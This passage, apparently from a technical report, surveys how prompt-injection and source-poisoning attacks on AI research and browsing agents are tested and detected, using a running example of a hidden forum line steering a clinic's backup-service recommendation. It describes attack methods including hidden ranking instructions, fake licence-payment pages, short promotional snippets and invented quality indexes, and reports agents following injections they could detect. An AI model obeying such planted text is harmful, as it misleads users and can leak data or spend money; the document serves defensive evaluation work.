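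In 2024, AgentDojo's attacks succeeded in less than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents, or 8% with a separate detector in place. Those results are for models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The benchmark is still in use, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) applies it to 13 models from six providers. However, its size has changed. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) counts 949 pairs of user and attacker tasks, so anyone comparing two AgentDojo scores should first check which version produced each.

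WASP tests agents that browse websites. According to *MUZZLE* (2026), it uses sandboxed versions of GitLab and Reddit, with handwritten attacks in places its designers chose. *Meta-SecAlign* defines WASP's two success rates. Intermediate success means the injection diverted the agent at some point, and end-to-end success means the agent completed the attacker's task. An agent that opens a settings page because an injection told it to, then returns to the user's request, counts as an intermediate success but not an end-to-end one.

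Intermediate and end-to-end success rates can be far apart, and writers don't always say which one they mean. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) reports that WASP found attack success rates between 16% and 86%, without naming the stage. *ceLLMate* (2025) describes WASP's end-to-end success rate as low, so the range probably refers to intermediate success. A reader who took 86% as the end-to-end rate would greatly overestimate how often agents completed the attacker's task.

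### Attacks that change only the prose

None of these benchmarks would be a good test for the steered clinic answer. Luo and colleagues note that their tasks centre on tool calls and don't include long research or reports. The clinic's agent makes the same tool calls whether it recommends Alder or Birch. Under InjecAgent's rule, an attack fails if the reply contains no harmful tool call, so the steered answer would count as evidence that the agent is safe.

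The obvious remedy is to score the text, but it is usually harder to tell whether an attack caused a piece of text than whether it caused a tool call. An agent almost never emails a staff list to a stranger unless it is attacked, so nearly every such email in an attacked run is due to the attack. But the clinic's agent might well recommend Alder without any attack.

Suppose the agent recommends Alder in 20 of 100 clean runs and in 50 of 100 attacked runs. A raw attack success rate of 50% would include answers the agent would have given anyway. The hidden line raised the rate by 30 percentage points. If it never stopped the agent from recommending Alder, it changed 30 of the 80 answers that would otherwise not have recommended Alder, or 37.5%. The evaluator still can't tell which 30 of the 50 recommendations the hidden line caused.

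In one experiment, Luo and colleagues scored the report itself. They invented five products in each of 20 consumer categories, such as robot vacuums, and made one product clearly the best. The attacker wanted the third-best product to win. In the injection condition, the attacker added three promotional pages for that product to the collection, each ending with a sentence that asked AI assistants to rank it first. Three 2026 models then researched each category in three rounds of searching and named a top pick.

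The best product was so clear that the agents chose it in every clean run, which removed the baseline problem. The agents read the attacker's pages in every attacked run and cited them in at least 98% of runs. Yet they made the attacker's product their top pick in only 5 of 100 runs when there was plenty of honest material, and in 1 of 100 when there was little. Neither rate differed significantly from the rate without an attack. When the promotional pages were the same but lacked the added sentence, the rates were 0 and 6 in 100, so the sentence had no consistent effect.

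This is encouraging for anyone worried about a crude line in a forum post. But the honest pages all pointed to one winner, whereas the clinic's choice is close, and a close choice should be easier to tip. The attackers also used one fixed sentence and didn't revise it when it failed. And the score records only the ranking. An answer that kept the right winner but dropped its rival's strengths would pass, so a test for the clinic should also count how many of the six important facts appear in clean and attacked runs. (What agents do with misleading pages that contain no instructions is a separate question, covered in a later section.)

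### Zscaler's test of 26 models

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* tests injections that the security company found on real fraudulent websites. One site posed as documentation for a piece of Python software and told AI agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make simulated payments without a spending limit, and ran it with 26 language models. Four of them paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

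The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text instructed AI systems to treat the site as official and rank it first. For this test, Zscaler removed the payment tool, gave each model the text of some web pages and asked which addresses it could trust. This test is closer to the clinic's problem because the attack succeeds when the model's answer contains a false judgement.

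| Pages given to the model | Models that accepted the fake site |
|---|---|
| The fake site alone | 1 of 26 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| The fake site and other web sources, but not the official site | 1 of 26 (GPT-5.4) |
| Pages including the official DeBank site | 0 of 26 |

Zscaler concludes that a trusted reference page improves the outcome. This is plausible, since a model that can see the real site can compare the fake with it. But the evidence is thin, because the results in adjacent rows differ by only one model. Zscaler also doesn't report how many times it ran each model, and a model that fails one time in ten would often look safe in a single run.

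For the same reason, "4 of 26" is a share of models, not an attack success rate. Each of the four models might pay every time or only occasionally. The payment test also gave the agent unlimited funds to measure the largest possible loss, so the maximum loss would be smaller for a business that requires a person to approve each payment.

The clinic can borrow the idea of a trusted reference for only some questions. An official page can show which website belongs to DeBank, but not whether Alder is a better choice than Birch, because each company uses its official page to promote its own product.

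### Attackers who adapt

None of the attacks described so far changed when they failed. A real attacker can try something else, so a fixed set of attacks tends to understate the risk. It also becomes less useful over time, because developers can train their models against published attacks. *ceLLMate*, for example, argues that WASP's attacks have become too weak to show whether a defence works.

An attacker can choose the best of several known attacks for each target. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes model this by counting a case as broken if any attack in a collection succeeds. If ten attacks each work on 5% of cases, an attacker with all ten could succeed on anywhere from 5% of cases, if the attacks all work on the same ones, to 50%, if they work on entirely different ones, even though each attack looks weak in the results.

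An adaptive test uses the results of earlier runs to decide what to try next. In *ANGLER*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared adaptive and non-adaptive attackers on nine simulated websites, giving both the same tasks and number of runs. Their adaptive method prioritizes attacks that almost worked. Averaged over eight agents, the end-to-end attack success rate was 20.36% with adaptation and 15.24% without it. The agents completed 61.9% of ordinary tasks when there was no attack and 44.4% under the adaptive attack.

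These are among the most recent figures for web agents, but they don't estimate the risk from D4. The averages mix injections in web pages with hostile text added to the user's own request, which a forum poster can't do. Huang and colleagues also restricted both attackers to a predefined range of attacks, which makes the comparison fair but leaves out attacks that a real attacker could try.

Other comparisons show a much larger gap. On shared attacker goals, *MUZZLE*'s automatically generated attacks succeeded end to end in 86.7% of runs, while WASP's fixed templates succeeded in 20%. However, these were goals for which *MUZZLE* had already found a working attack, which favours its result. *Prismata* (2026), a defence paper, reports that its main attacks succeeded against an undefended agent 85.5% of the time on average. A WASP attack succeeded only once against an undefended agent. A developer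 who had run only the WASP attack might have concluded that the agent hardly needed a defence.

NIST, the US standards agency, also lists the need for adaptive evaluations among the lessons from early agent-hijacking experiments by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute later helped design a public competition to find injections that would take over an agent without the user noticing. Gray Swan, the organiser, reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* that participants made more than 272,000 attempts and that at least some succeeded against every model.

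Because attacks in the competition had to go unnoticed, it is more relevant to steered answers than most tool-call tests are. But the finding that "no model was immune" is weak after so many attempts, because even a model with a failure rate of one in ten thousand would probably have failed at least once. The failure rates of individual models are more informative.

If an adaptive test finds no working attack, it shows only that the testers' method failed within its budget. Someone with more time or a better idea might still succeed. The *ceLLMate* project assumes that an attack has already worked, so it doesn't need to search for stronger ones. Its developers wrote a script that behaved like a completely hijacked browser agent and tried to create an access token on GitLab. Their permission system blocked all 12 attempts.

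This follows David C's advice to assume the worst an attacker could do with an agent's tools. It works well for unauthorised actions but doesn't help with the steered answer. The clinic wants its agent to recommend backup services, so no permission rule can block the recommendation of Alder.

### How many runs are enough

A test with no successful attacks doesn't show that the success rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no successes in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* for which this probability is 5%. For 300 runs,

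(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

An evaluator who sees no successful injections in 300 runs can rule out success rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a success.

A rate of 1% may sound safe, but attackers can try repeatedly. Over 100 independent attempts, the probability of at least one success is

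1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

So 300 clean runs are compatible with an attacker who has better than even odds of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. The forum poster doesn't need to write 100 posts, because each agent that reads the thread counts as another try. If 10,000 small businesses ask their agents about backup services and the hidden line steers 1% of the answers, about 100 businesses get a steered answer.

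Both calculations assume independent runs, but benchmark cases often aren't independent. AgentDojo's workspace setting has 240 cases, made by combining 40 user tasks with six attacker goals. If no attack succeeds, the formula gives an upper bound of 1.2%. But if the agent's response depends entirely on the attacker's goal, so that it refuses to forward a security code whatever the user has asked for, the 240 cases amount to only six independent trials, and the upper bound for a new goal is 39%. The appropriate bound is probably between these two, and reporting results for each attacker goal would help to show where.

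Repeating the same case can also add little information. If the evaluator sets the model to always choose the most likely word, 300 runs may produce nearly the same answer each time. Varying the question's wording, the surrounding documents and the injection gives more information from the same number of runs.

An average of 1% can also come from either an agent that follows any given injection 1% of the time or one that always follows one injection in 100 and never follows the rest. A random sample of injections would give both agents the same score, but an attacker who finds the injection that always works on the second agent can use it against every clinic that queries the agent.

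## Detecting injected text and hijacked behaviour

A prompt-injection test, usually run before release, measures how often attacks succeed against an agent. A run-time detector looks for an attack while the agent is working for a real user, so that the surrounding software can block a page or stop an action in time. Run-time detectors examine either what the agent reads (content detectors) or what it does (behaviour detectors).

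| | Content detector | Behaviour detector |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One retrieved page | The user's request, a record of what the agent read, and its action or answer |
| Decision | Whether the page addresses instructions to an AI agent | Whether the action or answer follows from the request or from someone else's instructions |
| Output | A score or a flag for the page | Allow, block or warn |
| Example at the clinic | Flags the hidden line in D4 before the agent reads it | Stops an email to an address that came from D4 |

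### Looking for instructions in a page

Ordinary web pages are full of instructions, such as button labels and help text, and a content detector has to pick out the ones meant to redirect an agent. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on this task in *BrowseSafe++*. Their benchmark contains 38,675 pairs of web pages. Each pair is the same page with and without an injection, so a detector can't score well just by learning which topics attackers prefer. About five in six pairs use injections that a browser agent came across on real websites between September 2025 and September 2026.

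The table shows results for some of the models, plus BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector that Chen and colleagues trained on other pairs from the benchmark. Half of the 18,350 test pages contained an injection. The detection rates are calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm figures, and are approximate because some models didn't give a valid answer for every page. Markdown is a simplified text version of a page.

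| Detector | Injected pages flagged, HTML | Clean pages flagged, HTML | Injected pages flagged, Markdown | Clean pages flagged, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% | 94% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% | 97% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% | 97% | 21.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% | 77% | 3.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% | 94% | 68.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 1.4% | 16% | 6.5% |

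A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Haiku 4.5 found as many injections in HTML as GPT-5.5 did, but it also flagged two-thirds of the clean pages.

BrowseSafe-Guard splits a page into overlapping windows of 512 tokens, scores each window, and takes the highest score as the page's score. It costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models. Its accuracy may partly reflect how the benchmark was made. A language model rewrote the page around each injection to protect privacy but left the injection unchanged. A detector trained on such pages could learn to spot passages whose style differs from their surroundings, which would help less on the real web.

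The benchmark probably also overstates how well every detector works. Real pages were included only if an existing classifier had flagged them or they matched one of 25 text patterns, so injections that escaped both are missing. About 96% of the injections are explicitly worded, like the hidden line in D4, so a subtler hint to AI assistants would be unlike most of the test cases.

A model that can detect an injection may still follow it. Fifteen of the models also worked as agents on the injected pages. In 74% of the 11,035 cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged that page when its only task was to classify it. "Followed" is broad here because the judge counted any movement towards the instruction, including a change of tone or format. Even so, an operator can't rely on an agent to ignore the hidden line in D4 just because its model can identify it.

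### Comparing an action with the request

Suppose hidden text in D4 leads the clinic's agent to email the staff list to an outsider. A behaviour detector can catch this with a provenance record, which states where each value in a tool call came from:

| Part of the email | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | An outside address | D4 |
| Attachment | The staff list | The clinic's files |
| Message | A short note | Written by the model |

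The clinic asked for a comparison of two backup services and never mentioned the address, which came from a forum page. Sending a private file there is suspicious no matter how the attacker worded the post.

Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, describe a detector that uses such records. It checks each tool call that would have an outside effect in up to three steps:

1. A classifier trained on earlier runs estimates the probability that the call is malicious. It uses features such as the order of the tool calls and the share of values from untrusted sources. The software allows the call if the probability is below 0.33 and blocks it at 0.66 or above.
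2. For calls in between, the software looks up recipients, account numbers and similar values in a list from earlier legitimate runs. It allows the call if the values are on the list and came from trusted sources.
3. A language model compares any remaining call with the user's request and allows or blocks it.

Sequeira and colleagues tested Agent-Sentry on 5,380 recorded runs of seven simulated agents that handled tasks such as banking and travel. An attack had succeeded in 2,081 of the runs. Agent-Sentry blocked 96.8% of the attacks and wrongly stopped 3.6% of the legitimate runs. The classifier settled most calls, and only 3.1% of the decisions went to the language model.

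False alarms were much more common on unfamiliar tasks. On 670 runs of handwritten tasks from AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, the same system blocked 90.9% of attacks but stopped 35.6% of legitimate runs. Many of these tasks tell the agent to take details from a document, for example to read a bill and pay it, so the legitimate account number comes from the same kind of source as an attacker's would. Research agents could have the same problem, since most of their material comes from other people's documents.

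The abstract gives better figures for these two benchmarks, with 94.3% of attacks blocked and 95.1% of legitimate runs allowed. These figures come from a version with handwritten checks that Sequeira and colleagues fitted and tested on the same runs. That version blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of legitimate runs when tested on runs it had not been fitted to.

The record can also be wrong, because the agent's model generates the source listed for each value, just as it generates citation markers. The software checks some of these sources against the documents, but Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that the system still depends on the model's attributions.

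An accurate record of where each value came from may not reveal a hijacked choice. Suppose the clinic's agent can place orders, and the hidden line leads it to order Alder. The record would show a trusted source for the name "Alder" because it appears in the clinic's own question, although D4 determined which of the two names the agent used. The steered answer involves no tool call, and Sequeira and colleagues exclude attacks that change only the text of an answer.

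### Keeping a record of documents nobody cited

The AgentWatcher detector (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) can examine a final answer as well as a tool call. It searches all the text the agent has retrieved, using a model's attention weights to find the three passages (about 210 tokens each) most strongly connected to the answer. A second model receives these passages, the user's task and the answer, and applies written rules about what counts as an injection. It replies yes or no and quotes any instruction it suspects. Operators can add their own rules, and a rule that treats instructions to promote a product as injections would cover the hidden line in D4.

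Wang and colleagues' main results are attack success rates and completed tasks, rather than detection and false-alarm rates:

| Test set | Attack success without AgentWatcher | Attack success with it | Clean tasks completed without it | Clean tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 22% | 0 to 1% | 73% | 71% |
| InjecAgent | 24 to 28% | 1 to 4% | Not measured | Not measured |
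| WASP | 31% | 2% | 99% | 99% |

The two-point drop on AgentDojo doesn't measure the false-alarm rate, because a false alarm on a task the agent would have failed anyway doesn't lower the score. On AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 48.3% of clean tasks. Wang and colleagues say some loss there is hard to avoid because harmless instructions can closely resemble malicious ones.

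AgentWatcher was also tested on six sets of long documents, for tasks such as summarising reports and answering questions. Attacks succeeded in up to 89% of cases without a defence and in at most 6% with AgentWatcher. These tests are closer to the steered answer than a tool-call test is, because the attack changes the text the model writes. However, an attack counted as successful if the model completed a separate task set by the attacker, which is easier to notice than a tilt towards Alder.

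For the clinic, the most useful feature of this design is that it searches everything the agent retrieved. The steered answer cites D1 and D2 but not D4, which contains the hidden line. A detector that received only the cited documents would correctly report that they were clean and miss the injected instruction.

One check takes about eight seconds, so Wang and colleagues suggest running the detector only before risky actions or searching only the most recently retrieved documents. The first shortcut could miss D4 because writing a recommendation wouldn't normally count as a risky action. The second could miss it if the agent read the forum near the start of a long search.

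Subagents create a similar gap. If one subagent reads D4 and reports only that forum users prefer Alder, the hidden line never enters the lead agent's context. To trace the recommendation back to D4, the operator needs a record of every document fetched, the text as the model received it, which agent read it, and what that agent passed on.

An uncited document isn't suspicious in itself. The steered answer doesn't cite D3 either, and D3 is Birch's harmless data sheet. An investigator can use the full record to identify which documents to examine, then run a deletion test to measure how much each one affected the answer.

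### A good ranking with a bad threshold

A detector that scores each page needs a threshold, and the software treats any page that scores above it as an attack. The detector's operating point is the threshold in use, together with the detection and false-alarm rates it produces. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks bad pages above good ones, and it doesn't depend on the threshold.

Suppose every clean page scores between 0.01 and 0.10 and every injected page scores between 0.20 and 0.40. The ranking is perfect, so the AUROC is 1, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 misses every injection. A threshold of 0.15 would catch them all.

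In *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (October 2026), Kumar and Sahaym found a similar result in filters that screen retrieved documents for poison. They compared ten filters on four document collections. On the medical collection, a filter they trained themselves caught every poisoned passage, but those passages were all much shorter than the genuine ones, so a filter that used only length would have done equally well. After they removed the difference in length, their filter still had an AUROC of 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of the poisoned passages at its usual threshold. With the threshold reset to allow 5% false alarms, it missed 32.1%.

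A common method for making poisoned test passages includes the target question word for word in each passage. When Kumar and Sahaym removed the question, the AUROC of RAGuard, a filter published by other researchers, fell from 0.953 to 0.758, and its miss rate rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. Resetting the threshold did not fix this, because RAGuard's scores no longer reliably ranked poisoned passages above clean ones. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it still missed 79.6% of the poisoned passages.

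The study is small, with 40 test questions per collection, and the largest collapse was in the researchers' own filter. But part of TrustRAG, another published system, went from missing nothing to missing 82.7% of the medical passages after the same change in length. Although these filters look for poisoned documents in general rather than for instructions, the threshold problem can affect any detector that turns a score into a decision.

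Of the 21 evaluations of poisoning defences that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, 12 gave no false-alarm rate at the threshold in use. One of the 12 concerns D-SCAN, which looks for poisoning in how a model spreads its attention across all the retrieved documents. *When Context Bites* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.93 for D-SCAN on three sets of questions. According to Kumar and Sahaym, word count alone separates the poisoned documents in that test from the clean ones with an AUROC of 0.999. Counting words would probably have worked better than D-SCAN on this test, though D-SCAN may not rely on length.

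Chen and colleagues report results for BrowseSafe-Guard at two thresholds, both chosen on pages outside the test set. On Markdown pages, the usual threshold catches about 94% of injections and flags 7.4% of clean pages, while a stricter one catches about 84% and flags 0.9%. The better choice depends partly on how rare injections are.

### When injected pages are rare

Suppose one page in 10,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 95% of injected pages with a 1% false-alarm rate. Among 10,000 pages, it will on average flag

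- 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 injected pages, and
- 9,999 × 0.01 = 99.99 clean pages.

The share of alerts that are real is

0.95 / (0.95 + 99.99) ≈ 0.0094, or 0.94%.

More than 99% of alerts are false, even though the detection and false-alarm rates both look good. Catching every injection would raise the share of real alerts to only 0.99%. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or roughly one in 10,500 clean pages.

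A detector's alerts are less reliable when attacks are rare, which benchmarks don't show because they contain so many attacks. On Chen and colleagues' HTML pages, half of which are injected, about 99% of BrowseSafe-Guard's alerts are correct. If one page in 10,000 were injected and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 0.7% of its alerts would be correct.

The benchmark was built from about 603,000 pages that a classifier had flagged, plus a sample of pages that matched the text patterns. After removing duplicates, Chen and colleagues had three language models vote twice on each of the remaining 1.09 million pages, and counted a page as injected if it received at least four of the six votes. Only 58,036 pages, or 5.3%, met this threshold. Even if the classifier had flagged all of them, at most about 11% of its alerts would have been confirmed. These figures don't show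 how common injections are on the web, because the models' votes may contain errors and the total number of pages the browser agent read is unknown.

False alarms also add up within a single task. If a research agent reads 200 clean pages and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them independently, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

Stopping the agent at every alert would therefore interrupt most long reports.

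Removing the flagged page and continuing is less drastic, but it still causes some clean tasks to fail. Chen and colleagues used BrowseSafe-Guard this way to protect an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The success rate of injections in their original wording fell from 4.0% to 1.4%, while the share of clean tasks completed fell from 97.9% to 91.2%. If only one task in 10,000 involved an injected page, the agent would fail about 25,000 extra clean tasks for each attack the detector prevented. Automatic blocking at this threshold makes sense only where attacks are much more common or a single one could do extreme harm. The clinic might prefer to let the agent keep reading after an alert but require a person to approve any email or order.

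These rates also apply only to attackers who don't react to the detector. An automated attacker that could revise each failed injection, with up to 64 attempts in total, succeeded on 84% of tasks with the detector and 94% without it.

### Unsupported claims and false pages

Injection detectors don't check whether a source supports a claim. If the agent misreads D2 and writes that Alder lost customers' data, a content detector has nothing to flag, since D2 contains no instructions. A behaviour detector also misses the error, because the agent produced the comparison the clinic asked for.

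Content detectors also don't check whether a page without instructions is true, so the fake review of Birch would pass. Sequeira and colleagues describe a similar case. A forged invoice that matches a real one except for the attacker's account number could get past Agent-Sentry's final check, because the user did ask the agent to pay the bill.

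## Misleading sources that contain no instructions

A page can mislead an agent without telling it to do anything. Suppose the forum post in D4 has no hidden line. Instead, its author praises a "Recovery Confidence Index", which he made up, and reports that Alder scores 94 on it and Birch 71. The clinic's agent writes:

> Alder looks like the better choice. It scores 94 on the Recovery Confidence Index, compared with Birch's 71 (D4), and costs a dollar less per user a month (D1, D3).

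As with the fake review of Birch, the citation is supported and faithful, and an injection detector would find no instruction in the page, but the clinic would still be choosing a service based on a number that doesn't measure anything.

D4 is now a poisoned source, and the agent has cited it accurately. Luo and colleagues call this "citation laundering", but it differs from a laundered citation as defined earlier because the cited page contains the claim.

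A page can also mislead when every statement on it is true. D4 might accurately list a dozen features of Alder that a small clinic would never use. Luo and colleagues describe an experiment in which true but distracting evidence lowered search agents' accuracy by an average of 5.9 percentage points.

### Thirteen words on a forum page

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied an attack they call WARP, in which the attacker adds text to a page that other people run, as in D4. They ran 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and restaurants, through three open-source research systems. Sites where anyone can post, mainly Reddit, supplied 17 to 23% of the URLs retrieved, and some pages came up repeatedly for differently worded questions.

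For each system and topic, the researchers chose the user-written page that the system retrieved most often. They added about 13 words to the snippet that the search engine returned for that page. The added words promoted something fictional, such as a Mexican restaurant near Austin. The researchers made the change in their own software, so no real page was affected.

| System | Runs that received the added text | Reports citing the page | Reports naming the promoted item | Reports naming it, among runs that received the text |
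|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| STORM | 76% | 55% | 37% | 49% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 34% | 22% | 38% |

According to the detailed results, the range in the last column, 38 to 51%, is the share of reports that name the promoted item, counting only runs in which the agent received the attacker's text. Across all runs, the share was 22 to 37%. The abstract instead describes the 38 to 51% range as the share of reports that cite the attacker's text.

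Getting an item mentioned in a report is also a weaker effect than getting it chosen. In the restaurant example, the report recommended the fictional restaurant alongside real ones. The clinic will buy only one backup service, so a changed recommendation would matter more to it than a passing mention of a rival.

The 13 words made up a large part of a snippet that normally has about 25. In another test, the agents read whole Reddit threads with about 130 words of promotion at the end. The added text was at most 4% of what they retrieved, yet when an agent had received it, 30 to 53% of the reports named the promoted item. The rate with the short text also varied by topic, from 45 to 100% for alternatives to a roadside assistance service to 0 to 30% for cryptocurrency investments. All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly small model, so these rates may not apply to current products.

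For commercial systems, Zhang and colleagues only counted citations, because an attack would have meant publishing false text on the live web. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's Deep Research. This suggests that Gemini is more exposed, but citations don't show which other pages an agent read or how it would have treated a false one.

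After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of a forum about medical supplements reported that people were already trying to manipulate AI answers through the forum. Zhang and colleagues then simulated such an attack on 460 questions about supplements, and Co-STORM recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

### One false document in a research task

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, used a stricter measure, the false-conclusion adoption rate. This is the share of completed reports that endorse a particular false conclusion. Reports that only mention or refute the conclusion don't count. The researchers used a language model as the judge, and it agreed with human annotators on 99.7% of 300 reports.

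Zhu and colleagues' framework, MisKnow-Agent, generates a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks, along with documents that support it. They added these documents to the search results of two open-source systems, each running on three different models. Without any planted documents, no report adopted the false conclusion. With one, an average of 54.7% did. More documents made little difference, with averages of 61.0% for three and 58.3% for five. Because the baseline was zero, these adoptions can be attributed to the planted documents.

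The 54.7% figure is for documents styled as research papers from prestigious institutions. With three planted documents, the average adoption rate was 61.0% for papers, 53.0% for blogs, 44.0% for news articles and 37.5% for social media posts. Timing had a larger effect. The rate was 40.5% when the false material arrived before the research began, 44.2% during the research, and 85.5% just before the agent wrote its report. An agent that reads a false claim early has more chances to find something that contradicts it.

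Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with search access, including the three that ran the research agents, had all classified as misleading. Being able to recognise a misleading document when asked did not stop a model from using it in a longer task, just as models followed injected instructions that they could detect.

Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. The researchers couldn't alter its web search, so they supplied the documents through its interface for local files. An agent may reasonably give more weight to a file from its user than to a stranger's web page, so these rates could overstate the risk from the web.

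Another benchmark, SafeSearch, adds one unreliable website to real search results. Luo and colleagues report that the most vulnerable system they tested had an attack success rate of 90.5% over 300 test cases, and that hard-to-verify misinformation was the most dangerous kind. They also list task hijacking among the benchmark's attack goals, so some of its cases may involve instructions.

### An invented measure of quality

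The clinic's new version of D4 follows an experiment by Luo and colleagues, who call the method "agenda seeding". The experiment used the same simulated product research as their injection test, in which one of five fictional products was clearly the best and the attacker promoted the third-best. Pages that only praised the attacker's product had little effect.

For agenda seeding, the attacker again published three pages, this time to change how the agent compared the products. One was a buying guide that agreed with the honest reviews, never mentioned the attacker's product, and claimed that most reviewers overlook an important measure. For portable power stations, this was the "Transient Load Stability Index", which does not exist. The other two pages, a laboratory report and a technical explanation, said the attacker's product scored far better on this measure than its rivals.

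| Model | Attacker's product ranked first, plenty of honest pages | Attacker's product ranked first, few honest pages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 22.5% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| All runs | 16.0% | 28.0% |

The study had 3,520 runs, but each figure in the bottom row comes from 100, and each figure for Kimi-K3 from only 20. Without an attack, the best product won every run. With the invented measure present, it won 80% of runs when there were many honest pages and 64% when there were few.

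At least 96% of the reports mentioned the attacker's invented measure. DeepSeek mentioned it in every report but rarely based its ranking on it. A test that only counted mentions would therefore rate DeepSeek as badly as the other two models, even though its recommendations were much safer.

In most runs, the agent also searched for the invented measure by name after reading about it. These searches explain part of the effect, but the attack could still succeed without the buying guide. Removing the guide lowered the attacker's success rate for Qwen and DeepSeek from 12.5% to 10.0% with many honest pages and from 27.5% to 18.8% with few. The agents often found the other two pages through their first, general searches.

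Luo and colleagues say the experiment shows only that the attack can work, because their collection of pages was small and their agent was simpler than commercial ones. They also turned off the models' extended reasoning, and a model that reasons at length might question an unfamiliar index more often.

### Exposure, adoption and recovery

In March 2026, a televised consumer investigation published fake online reviews and rankings of an invented fitness tracker, Apollo-9. Several chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang et al., 2026) cites this case as the motivation for HAE-GEO, a benchmark that records where in the process an agent goes wrong.

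HAE-GEO contains 72,039 ordinary web pages. For each of three attack levels, it adds 770 pages promoting fake brands. The claims and the number of pages stay the same, but the presentation becomes more convincing:

- At level 1, the pages simply assert the claim.
- At level 2, they place it in an ordinary-looking guide, ranking or review.
- At level 3, they add apparent corroboration, such as ratings, certifications, test reports and user feedback.

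None of the pages gives the agent instructions. The benchmark tracks five events in each run:

| Event | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Exposure | Sees a planted page or search result that names the fake brand |
| Adoption | Treats the brand as a candidate, or accepts a claim about it, before the final answer |
| Verification | Searches for independent evidence about the brand and opens a new page that is not part of the attack |
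| Recovery | Adopts the brand, verifies it, and then does not endorse it |
| Endorsement | Presents the brand favourably in the final answer, even as "worth considering" |

The main score, the fooled rate, is the share of exposed runs that end in endorsement. Among runs with adoption and later verification, the recovery rate is the share in which the agent drops the brand.

The invented index shows why an evaluator needs both measures. Suppose the clinic's agent reads about the index in 100 runs and accepts it in 60. In 30 of those 60, it looks for independent evidence, and in 6 of the 30 it then drops the index. In another 4 of the 60, it drops the index without checking. The final answer relies on the index in the remaining 50, so the fooled rate is 50/100 = 50% and the recovery rate is 6/30 = 20%.

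The developer could not tell from the fooled rate alone whether the agent should check more often or make better use of what it finds. In this example, 24 of the 30 checks did not change the answer, so more checking of the same kind would help only a little. The recovery rate is also imperfect because it includes runs in which the agent checked the index but dropped it for some other reason.

Bi and colleagues also score recognition, which is whether the agent identifies evidence as unverifiable or only apparently independent. Across ten agents, recognition got worse as the false evidence became more convincing. Agents that searched in several rounds endorsed fake brands less often than those that received all the evidence at once, but they weren't consistently better at recognising the false evidence. An agent can leave out a fake product because it prefers another, so it might endorse the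 fake one when the real alternatives are weaker.

### How hard is it to write into a cited source?

Evaluators can also assess an agent's sources without planting anything. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the content-injection barrier, a rating of how hard it would be for an outsider to publish text under a publisher's name. Sites that require only registration, such as Reddit, X and personal blogs, have a low barrier. The researchers used language models to classify publishers from their web addresses and domain registration records, and settled disagreements by hand.

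Researchers asked search products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 280 questions about political parties and collected 4,200 answers. Official party websites made up 60 to 65% of the citations in Japan but only 25 to 45% in the United States. Low-barrier sources accounted for about 30% of citations. The answers tended to match these sources less closely than they matched others, so counting citations may overstate the influence of low-barrier sources.

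In the follow-up *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,861 answers about 13 parties in the same two countries. Answers about ruling parties relied more on low-barrier sources than answers about opposition parties did, perhaps because more people write about the party in power. Telling the product about the user's political views and knowledge made little difference.

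The three products differed. When their answers cited few official sources, their search results usually contained few as well. Developers may therefore improve citations more by changing how the product searches than by telling the model to cite better sources.

A source with a high barrier can still be unreliable. Outsiders would find it hard to alter a party's website, but the party uses the site to make its case. At the clinic, D3 would probably get a better rating than D4 because only Birch can edit D3, but Birch uses D3 to report that its own record is spotless. The barrier measures the risk of outside tampering, so an evaluator has to consider the publisher's interests separately.

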